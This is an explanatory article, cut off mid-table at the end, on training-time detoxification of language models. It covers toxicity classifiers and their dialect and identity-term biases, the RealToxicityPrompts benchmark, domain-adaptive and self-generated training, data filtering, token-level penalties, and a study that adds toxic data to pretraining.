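# Training-time detoxification of language models

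## What toxic output is and how it is measured

Training-time detoxification means changing how a language model is trained so that it is less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. Developers can remove abusive text from the training data, label it so that the model can distinguish it from other text, or train a finished model further on inoffensive text. Most of the evidence on how well this works depends on one test set and two automatic classifiers, whose quirks affect almost every result in the field.

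### Why language models write insults

A language model is a program that assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

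Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a text of N tokens it is

loss = −(1/N) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token N | all earlier tokens)]

A token to which the model assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the total loss before averaging, and a token at 1% adds 4.6. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, and lower is better for both. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model that reached a loss of 2.40 per token on text held back from training. This is a perplexity of about 11, which means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 11 equally likely tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000.

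The loss formula treats polite and abusive tokens the same way. If a forum comment in the training text ends in a slur, a model that assigned the slur a higher probability has a lower loss. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to imitate internet text, including its offensive comments, as Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) note in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A model that has become worse at predicting abuse will also have a higher loss on any test text containing abuse, even if it has lost no useful ability. This makes a rise in perplexity after detoxification hard to interpret without knowing what text produced it.

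### The definition and the score

Researchers mostly borrow their definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and that publishers used to moderate comments. On its page *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw calls a comment toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and will probably make someone leave the discussion. The definition covers language from swearing to threats, but it leaves out politely worded harms, such as a model repeating a stereotype. Welbl and colleagues set stereotypes aside for that reason.

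The part of the definition about leaving a discussion is open to dispute. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged while it drives others away. The paper also reports that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas the people who labelled Jigsaw's training comments could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.

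Perspective is a toxicity classifier, a model that gives a text a score from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely people are to find the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. In an example from Jigsaw's documentation, quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, meaning that 8 in 10 people would call it toxic. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a vicious remark that only half of readers recognise as toxic. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher.

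Researchers disagree about whether to read the score as a literal probability. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) treated it as calibrated, as did Welbl's group. On that reading, about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 are toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix that no real website has. Suppose that 4 in 100 comments on a site are toxic, and that its toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble Jigsaw's. A comment scoring 0.7 would then have roughly a 9% chance of being toxic. Researchers can still use the scores to rank texts and to compare how often models produce high-scoring ones, which is their main use in detoxification research.

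Human ratings give that use some support. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers rated 100 web documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. Agreement fell to 80% on 100 texts written by a language model, perhaps because Jigsaw had trained the classifier on people's comments. People also disagree with one another. The raters Welbl and colleagues hired scored 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

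The other classifier that recurs in this research is Detoxify, which Laura Hanu and the content-moderation company Unitary released in 2020. Its three models are publicly available. Unitary trained them on comments from three public Jigsaw competitions. According to the model card for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, up to ten annotators rated each comment from "not toxic" to "very toxic". Detoxify therefore reflects Jigsaw's notion of toxicity. Its scores also depend heavily on single words. In *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article, Hanu and two colleagues reported that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7%, and that removing "stupid" lowered the score to 0.05%.

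### Identity terms and dialect

This dependence on words does the most damage when a harmless word often appears in toxic comments. Early classifiers trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), by Jigsaw's own researchers, traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Adding 4,620 harmless passages that contained such identity terms reduced the bias without hurting the classifier's general accuracy.

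Dialect causes a similar error. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained on two widely used Twitter datasets were about twice as likely to label a tweet offensive or abusive if it was in African-American English. Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary sentence in that dialect, and 6% to "I saw him yesterday". Part of the error came from the people who labelled the data. Annotators rated fewer of the African-American English tweets as offensive when Sap's group told them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Annotators' beliefs also affect their labels. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites work in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African-American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black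 language toxic.

These errors have persisted since they were discovered. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran Detoxify's original model on 10,000 tweets in African-American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and found average scores of 0.28 and 0.15. Ghimire had no human ratings and assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. In a larger audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. They found that the services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to detect hate speech and missed much hate speech that used no such terms. In earlier tests that the audit cites, Perspective had done better than academic classifiers and had shown no systematic bias against particular groups, but those tests did not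 cover dialect.

The bias affects both data filtering and evaluation in detoxification. A filter built on such scores removes harmless text by and about minorities along with the abuse. When the same classifier grades the resulting model, a model that avoids mentioning gay people may score better than one that writes about them kindly.

### RealToxicityPrompts

To compare models, researchers need a standard set of prompts. Gehman and colleagues built one from sentences on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens on average, became a prompt for a model to continue. About 22,000 of the prompts scored as toxic themselves and 77,000 did not. The non-toxic prompts are the more informative test, since many users will never type an insult.

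A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores them all. Two summary figures follow:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

In an invented example, a model writes three continuations for each of two prompts. The continuations of the first prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and those of the second score 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected maximum toxicity is the average of the two highest scores, 0.7 for the first prompt and 0.3 for the second, which is 0.5. Only the first prompt has a continuation that scores at least 0.5, so the toxicity probability is one half. However, only one of the six continuations was toxic, and their average score was about 0.24. Both measures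 describe the worst of many continuations, and are well above what a user would see in a single one.

Gehman's group tested several models of the time as their developers had released them. The table gives the results for three from OpenAI.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
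|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

GPT-2, the usual starting point for later experiments, produced toxic text at least once in 25 continuations for 48% of the non-toxic prompts and 88% of the toxic ones. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, the 48% figure would mean that about 2.6% of single continuations were toxic. Because prompts differ, the true rate must be somewhat higher. GPT-3 scored almost the same, despite having roughly 1,500 times as many parameters as this version of GPT-2.

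### Changing scores and the end of Perspective

All these figures date from 2020, and Jigsaw has since retrained Perspective's classifier from time to time, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts sentences with Perspective in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text was unchanged.

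The same thing happened to published results. One detoxification method was published with an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but when Pozzobon's group rescored the same outputs only months later, they got 23.6%. Rescoring also reordered a public ranking of 37 models, moving one OpenAI model up from 35th place to 23rd. A new method can therefore seem to beat an old one only because its researchers scored their outputs later. Comparing results across papers requires rescoring the outputs together, but comparisons within one paper are fairly safe if the researchers scored everything at the same time.

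That remedy still works in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will end Perspective on 31 December, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and will not help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to recheck an old score or score a new model with Perspective. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will let researchers check how closely a successor matches it on existing text. With Detoxify, researchers can keep a copy of the exact model, but Unitary warns that the versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from its own software library.

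### Toxic text in the training data, and where to intervene

Gehman and colleagues also ran Perspective over the roughly eight million web documents on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2, and about 4.3% scored as toxic. OpenAI had excluded some offensive Reddit communities when it gathered links to these documents, but at least 63,000 of the documents had also been shared in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

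In C4, the web corpus that Welbl's group used, the toxic share was only 0.6%. The corpus had already been filtered with a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms, which also removes innocent uses of those words. Without a prompt, the model trained on C4 had a toxicity probability of 0.16, compared with 0.33 for GPT-2. With non-toxic prompts, however, it reached 0.44, only slightly better than GPT-2, and with toxic prompts the two were nearly equal. The models also differed in size and design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small amount of toxic text in the training data is enough for a model to produce more when a prompt leads toward it.

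Developers can intervene at several stages. Before pretraining, they can filter the data by dropping every document whose toxicity score exceeds a threshold. During pretraining, they can keep all the text but put a control token, such as "good" or "bad", before each piece, and then give the model the "good" token when it is in use. After pretraining, they can continue training on non-toxic text alone, which is called domain-adaptive pretraining. They can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and steer or screen its words as it generates them. Researchers often compare the training methods with this last approach, which can be slow. One steering technique that Gehman's group tried took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

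## Further training on non-toxic text, from GPT-2 to a 530-billion-parameter model

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) on non-toxic text costs far less than pretraining a new model, and the result runs as fast as the original.

### DAPT on GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues tried DAPT on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They took OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus with about eight million documents, and followed three steps:

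1. They scored the documents with Perspective.
2. They kept the least toxic 2%, about 150,000 documents, none of which scored above 0.032.
3. They continued ordinary training on these documents for three epochs, or passes through the text, with the same loss as in pretraining.

This procedure makes insults less probable only indirectly. A model's probabilities for the next token always add up to 1, so raising the probability of the words in inoffensive documents lowers the probability of other words.

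DAPT lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 48% to 23% on the non-toxic half-sentence prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, and from 88% to 59% on the toxic ones. Gehman's group also trained GPT-2 on a similar number of the most toxic documents, which raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 77%. A small amount of text can therefore shift a model a long way in either direction. Only the slow steering technique did better than DAPT, with 17% on non-toxic prompts and 49% on toxic ones. Control tokens lowered the figure for non-toxic prompts only to 44%.

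DAPT raised GPT-2's perplexity on web text by about 3%, from 18.04 to 18.57. Perplexity rose just as much on the non-toxic part of the test text, so a harmless loss of skill at predicting abuse doesn't seem to explain the increase. Training on the toxic documents also raised perplexity, to 18.53. The increase seems to come from training on any narrow selection of text.

Gehman's group asked whether a model can ever fully forget toxic text, given the 59% on toxic prompts. They suggested that GPT-2 might have memorised some of it, or that toxic examples might have a stronger lasting effect on the model than others. The DAPT documents also contain almost no insults, so a model trained on them gets little practice at continuing an insulting sentence politely.

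### Training a model on its own text

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, tested DAPT on five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the largest three times the size of GPT-3. All five had the same pretraining corpus, and before DAPT they were about equally toxic, with toxicity probabilities of 57% to 59% across all prompts, both toxic and non-toxic. They concluded that toxicity comes from the training data and not from model size. The experiment directly supports only the point about size, because they did not vary the data.

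They also proposed replacing the web documents with text the model generates itself, a method they named SGEAT (self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training). In its best version, the model first writes 100,000 texts without a prompt. Perspective scores them for toxicity, and the researchers cut the 25,000 least toxic texts in half. The model then writes four new continuations of each first half, for another 100,000 texts. The researchers keep the 50,000 least toxic of these, a third as many documents as DAPT used, and train the model on them in the ordinary way.

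Wang's group gave two reasons why a model's own text might work better. One is exposure bias: in training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it predicts from tokens it has produced itself, including its own mistakes. Training on self-generated text reduces this mismatch. The other reason is that such training acts on what the model is already likely to write, where changes matter most. Its own text was indeed more predictable to the 1.3-billion-parameter model than web text, with a perplexity of 5.98 compared with 7.93.

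Another test suggests that exposure bias is only part of the explanation. When Wang's group trained the smallest model on text written by the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the smallest model's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41. It fell to 0.39 with training on its own text and to 0.44 with DAPT. More than half of SGEAT's advantage over DAPT therefore remained when another model wrote the text.

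Wang's group trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 144,000 comments from a Jigsaw dataset that human annotators had marked as non-toxic, and the model's toxicity probability rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. They thought this was mainly because the comments were not clean enough. The comments' average Perspective score was 0.17, about the same as unfiltered web text, whereas the SGEAT texts averaged 0.03. The group also suspected that online comments were too unlike the text the model had originally learned from. Very clean text could also work poorly if it lacked variety. When the model generated all its training texts from one exceptionally mild prompt, their average toxicity was close to zero, but training on them lowered the model's toxicity probability only to 52%.

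In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models already trained to follow instructions. They had each model find and rewrite toxic sentences in its own output, then trained it to prefer the rewritten version to the original. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of which are hostile but contain no swear words. Before this training, the models gave toxic replies to 34% to 40% of the prompts. Afterwards, they did so for 8% to 21.5%.

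### Larger models

The table shows the toxicity probability of four of Wang's five models and their average accuracy on nine tests of reading, reasoning and common sense.

| Parameters | Toxicity, untreated | Toxicity, DAPT | Toxicity, SGEAT | Accuracy, untreated | Accuracy, DAPT | Accuracy, SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 46.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 54.3% | 54.7% | 54.4% |
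| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 60.0% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% |

SGEAT beat DAPT at every size, but both methods reduced toxicity least in the largest model. SGEAT lowered toxicity probability by 27 percentage points in the smallest model and by 16 in the largest. Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models need more effort to detoxify, but part of the difference may be due to the learning rate. They used half the rate for the largest model that they used for the others, so each training step changed its parameters less. From 357 million to 8.3 billion parameters, where the learning rate was the same, the toxicity probability after SGEAT rose only from 36% to 38%.

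More training reduced the largest model's toxicity further. With twice as much self-generated text, toxicity fell to 41% and accuracy was 62.0%. With five epochs instead of three, toxicity fell to 39%, but accuracy dropped to 58.8%, below that of the untreated 8.3-billion-parameter model. Wang's group attributed this drop to overfitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely and gets worse at other tasks.

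SGEAT worked better on the largest model when it trained only adapters, which are small extra layers inserted into a model, and left the original parameters unchanged. This brought the model's toxicity to 41% and its accuracy to 63.3%, both better than with ordinary SGEAT. Adapters made almost no difference in the 8.3-billion-parameter model.

SGEAT raised perplexity more than DAPT did. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose from 10.18 to 10.40 with DAPT and to 11.19 with SGEAT. The increase with SGEAT was 1.01 on all the test documents and 0.91 on the least toxic tenth, so very little of it came from the model becoming worse at predicting toxic text.

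Perspective's scores exaggerated the improvement compared with human ratings. For each of 300 prompts, Wang's group had five people judge the continuation that Perspective rated most toxic out of 25. For the largest model, SGEAT lowered the average human score from 0.42 to 0.38 and the average Perspective score from 0.57 to 0.46. The human and Perspective scores still matched closely on which of the 19 models tested were more toxic, with a correlation of 0.97.

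Developers can also combine SGEAT with screening. Wang's group generated up to four attempts at each continuation with the 1.3-billion-parameter SGEAT model, stopping at the first that Perspective rated non-toxic. Toxicity probability fell to 21% with no loss of accuracy, but this overstates the improvement because Perspective both selected and graded the output. DExperts, which uses two extra models to steer each word choice, reached 18% without SGEAT but cut the untreated model's accuracy from 54.3% to 46.2%.

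### African-American English and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers and human annotators both tend to mistake dialect and identity terms for abuse, so "non-toxic" training text is likely to contain too little of either. To measure the effect, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied DAPT to a medium-sized GPT-2 with comments that people had labelled as non-toxic. They then measured the model's perplexity on several kinds of tweets, including tweets in African-American English and their counterparts in what the researchers called "White-aligned" English.

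| Tweets | Perplexity before DAPT | Perplexity after DAPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, White-aligned English | 70 | 222 | 3.2 times |
| Non-toxic, White-aligned English | 62 | 156 | 2.5 times |
| Non-toxic, African-American English | 193 | 540 | 2.8 times |
| Non-toxic, mentioning a minority identity | 129 | 425 | 3.3 times |

The last row is the most worrying. DAPT damaged the model's predictions of harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim" about as much as its predictions of toxic tweets. The extra harm to African-American English was smaller, but the model was already much worse at that dialect. Xu's group blamed biased labels in the training data. They also asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from GPT-2 with those from models detoxified by DAPT and three other methods. The detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in African-American English,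 especially at staying on topic.

Much of the overall damage probably came from the choice of training text. Perplexity more than doubled even on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, whereas DAPT on filtered web pages had raised it by 3% in Gehman's test on web text. Xu's group acknowledged that training on comments and testing on tweets accounted for some of the increase. That mismatch cannot easily explain why perplexity rose more on tweets that mention minorities than on other tweets.

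Wang and colleagues offered a partial reply by measuring their 1.3-billion-parameter model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people, following a test by Welbl's group. SGEAT raised perplexity by about 9% for sentences about both male and female actors. Among ethnic groups, the increase ranged from about 9% for sentences about people of European descent to 10% for those about Hispanic people, on which the untreated model already did worst. These gaps are much smaller than the ones Xu's group found. However, the test does not address the finding on African-American English, because Wikipedia sentences about minorities are not written in a minority dialect.

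### One set of texts for many models

SGEAT requires every model to write its own training text. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, had one old model, GPT-2 XL, write a single set of texts that could detoxify others. They first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech. They then generated text by comparing the original with this toxic copy, giving each possible next token the score

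score = log p(token, original model) − log p(token, toxic copy)

and choosing tokens with high scores more often. Suppose that the original gives two words a probability of 20% each, while the toxic copy gives one of them 20% and the other 5%. The second word is then four times as likely to appear in the new text. To keep the text grammatical, the method considers only tokens that the original model finds at least a tenth as probable as its favourite.

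The mathematical argument for this method uses an approximation that holds when the two models have similar parameters. For a whole text x,

score(x) ≈ (original parameters − toxic parameters) · ∇ log p(x)

where ∇ log p(x) is the direction in which training on x would move the original model's parameters. A high-scoring text therefore pushes the parameters away from those of the toxic copy, and training on it partly does the reverse of training on hate speech. This reasoning applies only to GPT-2 XL. Other models have different parameters, so Lu's group had to find out by experiment whether the texts worked on them.

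They generated 640 texts of up to 256 tokens and trained three newer models on them. The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen prompts, as scored by Detoxify, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 78% | 28% | 34.4% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 60% | 33% | 39.3% | 34.0% |
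| LLaMA-2 7B | 58% | 29% | 41.7% | 36.3% |

Perspective's scores also fell sharply, for example from 42% to 14% for LLaMA-2. But the models lost considerable knowledge. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the three models lost between a third and almost half of their advantage over guessing. Their writing also became more repetitive. Training ran for 3,000 steps with eight texts each, so each text came up about 37 times.

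Cutting the learning rate to one-fifth was not clearly better. LLaMA-2's toxicity probability fell only to 55%, yet its MMLU accuracy still dropped to 37.3%. Ordinary text from GPT-2 XL, written without the toxic copy, gave almost the same results at that rate (57% and 37.8%). For LLaMA-2, most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from training on a weaker model's writing. Lu and colleagues tried the ordinary text only at the lower rate, so it is unclear how much the text written with the toxic copy contributed to the large reductions. On Falcon, DExperts did better on both measures, with 30% toxicity and 37.9% on MMLU, although it requires running a toxic model alongside the main one.

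Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a toxic model to guide the rewriting of hate speech into harmless text with a similar meaning. Further training on the rewritten text lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 42% to 18%. They used Detoxify both to help choose among the rewritten versions and to score the trained models, so the training text was partly tailored to the test. They proposed the method for cleaning data before pretraining, but tested it only by further training models that had already been pretrained.

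## Removing toxic text before pretraining, and the case for keeping it

DAPT and SGEAT start from a model that has already learned to write abusive text. Developers who filter the pretraining data try to prevent the model from learning this, but they have to pretrain a new model for each filtering threshold they want to test.

### Filtering C4 at three thresholds

Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective at thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, which kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version. All three thresholds are far below 0.5, the usual cut-off for toxic text. Only 0.6% of C4 reached that cut-off, so Perspective had rated more than 99% of the documents removed at 0.05 as probably not toxic.

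The filter reduced toxicity probability from 0.44 to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but it also made the model much less capable. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a narrative passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The model's loss rose to about that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, so filtering hurt prediction about as much as making the model 70% smaller.

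Loss rose by 34% on the most toxic text and by 7% on the least toxic. The filter is largely meant to raise loss on toxic text, but the increase on the least toxic text is a real decline in skill. At the unfiltered model's average loss of 2.40, a 7% increase would raise perplexity from 11 to 13, and a 34% increase would raise it to 25.

Loss on harmless text rose more when the text was about minorities or in African-American English, much as Xu and colleagues found for DAPT. Perspective tends to give such text higher scores, and at a threshold of 0.05 even a slight bias is enough to get it removed. For example, the filter would remove a harmless article about gay people that scored 0.06.

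Welbl's group also asked people to rate the models' output. For the strongly filtered models, the raters judged most of the texts with high toxicity scores to be non-toxic. Any imperfect classifier has this problem once real toxicity becomes rare. Suppose a classifier flags every toxic text and 2% of harmless ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are toxic, 18 of its 118 flags (15%) are wrong. If only 10 are toxic, about 20 of its 30 flags (two-thirds) are wrong.

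### Lost text or lost quality

A model trained on only 22% of a corpus has less to learn from, whatever was removed. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared toxicity filters with quality filters, which also shrink the corpus. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4, then fine-tuned each on question-and-answer sets from several fields. Their quality classifier favoured text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The table shows the change in average performance on the questions relative to a model trained on all the data.

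| What the filter removed | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| The least toxic text | 92% | +1.7 |
| The lowest-quality text, mild filter | 91% | +2.5 |
| The lowest-quality text, strict filter | 46% | +0.7 |
| The highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1 |

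Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that the toxicity filters might have hurt performance simply by removing data. The amount of data removed cannot be the only factor, though, because the strict quality filter removed more than half the data and performance still rose slightly. Their measurements suggest that the toxicity filters also removed some of the better text. Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as the average C4 document and had higher quality scores than low-toxicity documents. Books are an extreme case because their prose is well edited but often contains swearing and sex. When the researchers removed books from another corpus, the Pile, they lost 7% of the data and question answering fell by 2.7. Removing computer code took out 19% of the data but lowered question answering by only 0.1.

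The toxicity filters reduced toxic output, but they also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models that recognised it best were trained on data filtered the opposite way, with the least toxic text removed. Quality filters, which developers use to make models more capable, improved recognition by about 2% but also increased toxic output.

Two later experiments controlled for the amount of training data. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 160 million to about 1 billion parameters on web text. They replaced every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text. Perplexity on non-toxic text fell slightly in all four models, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell by one to two percentage points. In one of the two largest models, toxicity probability across all prompts dropped from 59% to 36%.

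In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models, which learn partly by filling in missing words, on a corpus of only 100 million words. Removing toxic sentences hurt performance about as much as removing the same number of non-toxic sentences.

When text is scarce, much of the general damage from filtering therefore seems to come from having less text to train on, and developers with text to spare could avoid most of it by replacing what they remove. However, these models were small, and Coalson's group used a looser threshold than the strictest one in Welbl's experiment, so the results do not show how much of the 15-point drop on LAMBADA at that strictest threshold came from losing text. Replacement also does little for African-American English, because the new text has to pass the same biased filter.

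### Penalising or rewriting toxic passages

Filtering whole documents is crude if a long, well-written document contains only a few offensive lines. The main method that Coalson and colleagues proposed, IF-Guide, works on single tokens instead. It relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted for more or less. The researchers proceeded as follows:

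1. They trained an ordinary model and collected prompts with toxic continuations and prompts with harmless ones.
2. For each training token, they estimated how much it made the toxic continuations more likely, and subtracted the same estimate for the harmless continuations. The subtraction screens out common words that make all text more likely.
3. They selected the highest-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of the corpus.
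4. They trained a new model with the usual loss on most tokens and the opposite loss on the selected ones.

For each document, the new loss is

loss = −(sum of log p over ordinary tokens) + λ × (sum of log p over selected tokens)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers used 1. The model lowers its loss by making ordinary tokens more probable and the selected tokens less probable. It still reads the selected tokens as context for later ones.

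IF-Guide lowered toxicity probability to 6.5% in the same model where filtering had reached 36%. It also raised perplexity on non-toxic text by 19%, from 18.7 to 22.2, and lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 50.9% to 46.4%. The perplexity increase grew with model size, from 4% in the smallest model to 29% in a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. Coalson's group attributed this to the small training corpus and expected the method to do better with more data, but did not test that. When they used the same loss to further train finished models, perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and toxicity probability still fell to between a quarter and an eighth of its original level. Using this method from the start of pretraining therefore seems to have harmed language modeling more than using it afterward, for a similar reduction in toxicity.

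Developers can also rewrite toxic passages to remove the toxicity and keep the other content. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes a test on 100,000 pairs of posts from the political board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene comments. Perspective gave the rewritten posts lower toxicity scores than conversations that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had written from scratch. These scores don't show how toxic a model trained on the rewritten posts would be.

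Shao and colleagues trained models on their rewritten hate speech, which lowered GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability from 54% to 18%. Their abstract reports a drop from 42% to 18%, but 42% is the figure for two earlier detoxification methods. For hostility towards disabled people, which the training text did not cover, the probability fell from 40% to 19%. When a model was simply instructed to rewrite the text politely, training on the result lowered toxicity only to 48%. Most of the improvement came from suppressing words that a second, deliberately toxic model was likely to produce.

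The models trained on rewritten text became more repetitive. The share of distinct three-word sequences in GPT-2 XL's output fell from 0.46 to 0.22. LLaMA-2's output became harder for an untreated copy of the model to predict, with perplexity rising from 7.5 to 18.4, which suggests the writing was less natural. Knowledge declined less, with GPT-2 XL's accuracy on MMLU falling from 31.8% to 30.8%.

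### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity, it might also make them harder to correct later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after post-training, and that by that measure, including some toxic text helps.

Their argument concerns how a model represents concepts. As it processes text, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles, and some overlap. Li's group defined the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

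entanglement(i) = max over all j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the vector of length 1 in the direction of concept i. The product is 0 for two directions at right angles and 1 for two on the same line. Suppose the product for toxicity and informal speech is 0.8. Moving the activations one unit away from toxicity then also moves them 0.8 units away from informal speech, so the model's text becomes stiffer as well as more polite.

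To test whether rare concepts are more entangled, the researchers trained tiny models with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns. With N patterns in M dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. The overlap in the trained models was higher, at about 0.8 on average. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples. By analogy, a model trained on very clean text might represent toxicity in a way that overlaps more with other concepts.

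The researchers then pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Every version had the same amount of text from C4, so none lost clean text to make room for 4chan posts. One version had no 4chan posts, and in the others the posts made up 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the total text. The researchers trained each version twice.

To test how the models represented toxicity, the researchers fitted a probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Each probe was a simple classifier trained to distinguish toxic from harmless text using only the model's activations. The probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the 25% model than in the model trained on C4 alone. That difference is small, but the 25% model also had more heads with especially accurate probes, and those heads matter most for the next step.

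Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text, without changing its parameters. Li and colleagues chose 30 attention heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity at each step, with weak, medium or strong force. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, fine-tuning on instructions and good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The table compares the model trained on clean text with the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. The researchers scored toxicity with Perspective, here on a scale from 0 to 100, and measured loss on web text.

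| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
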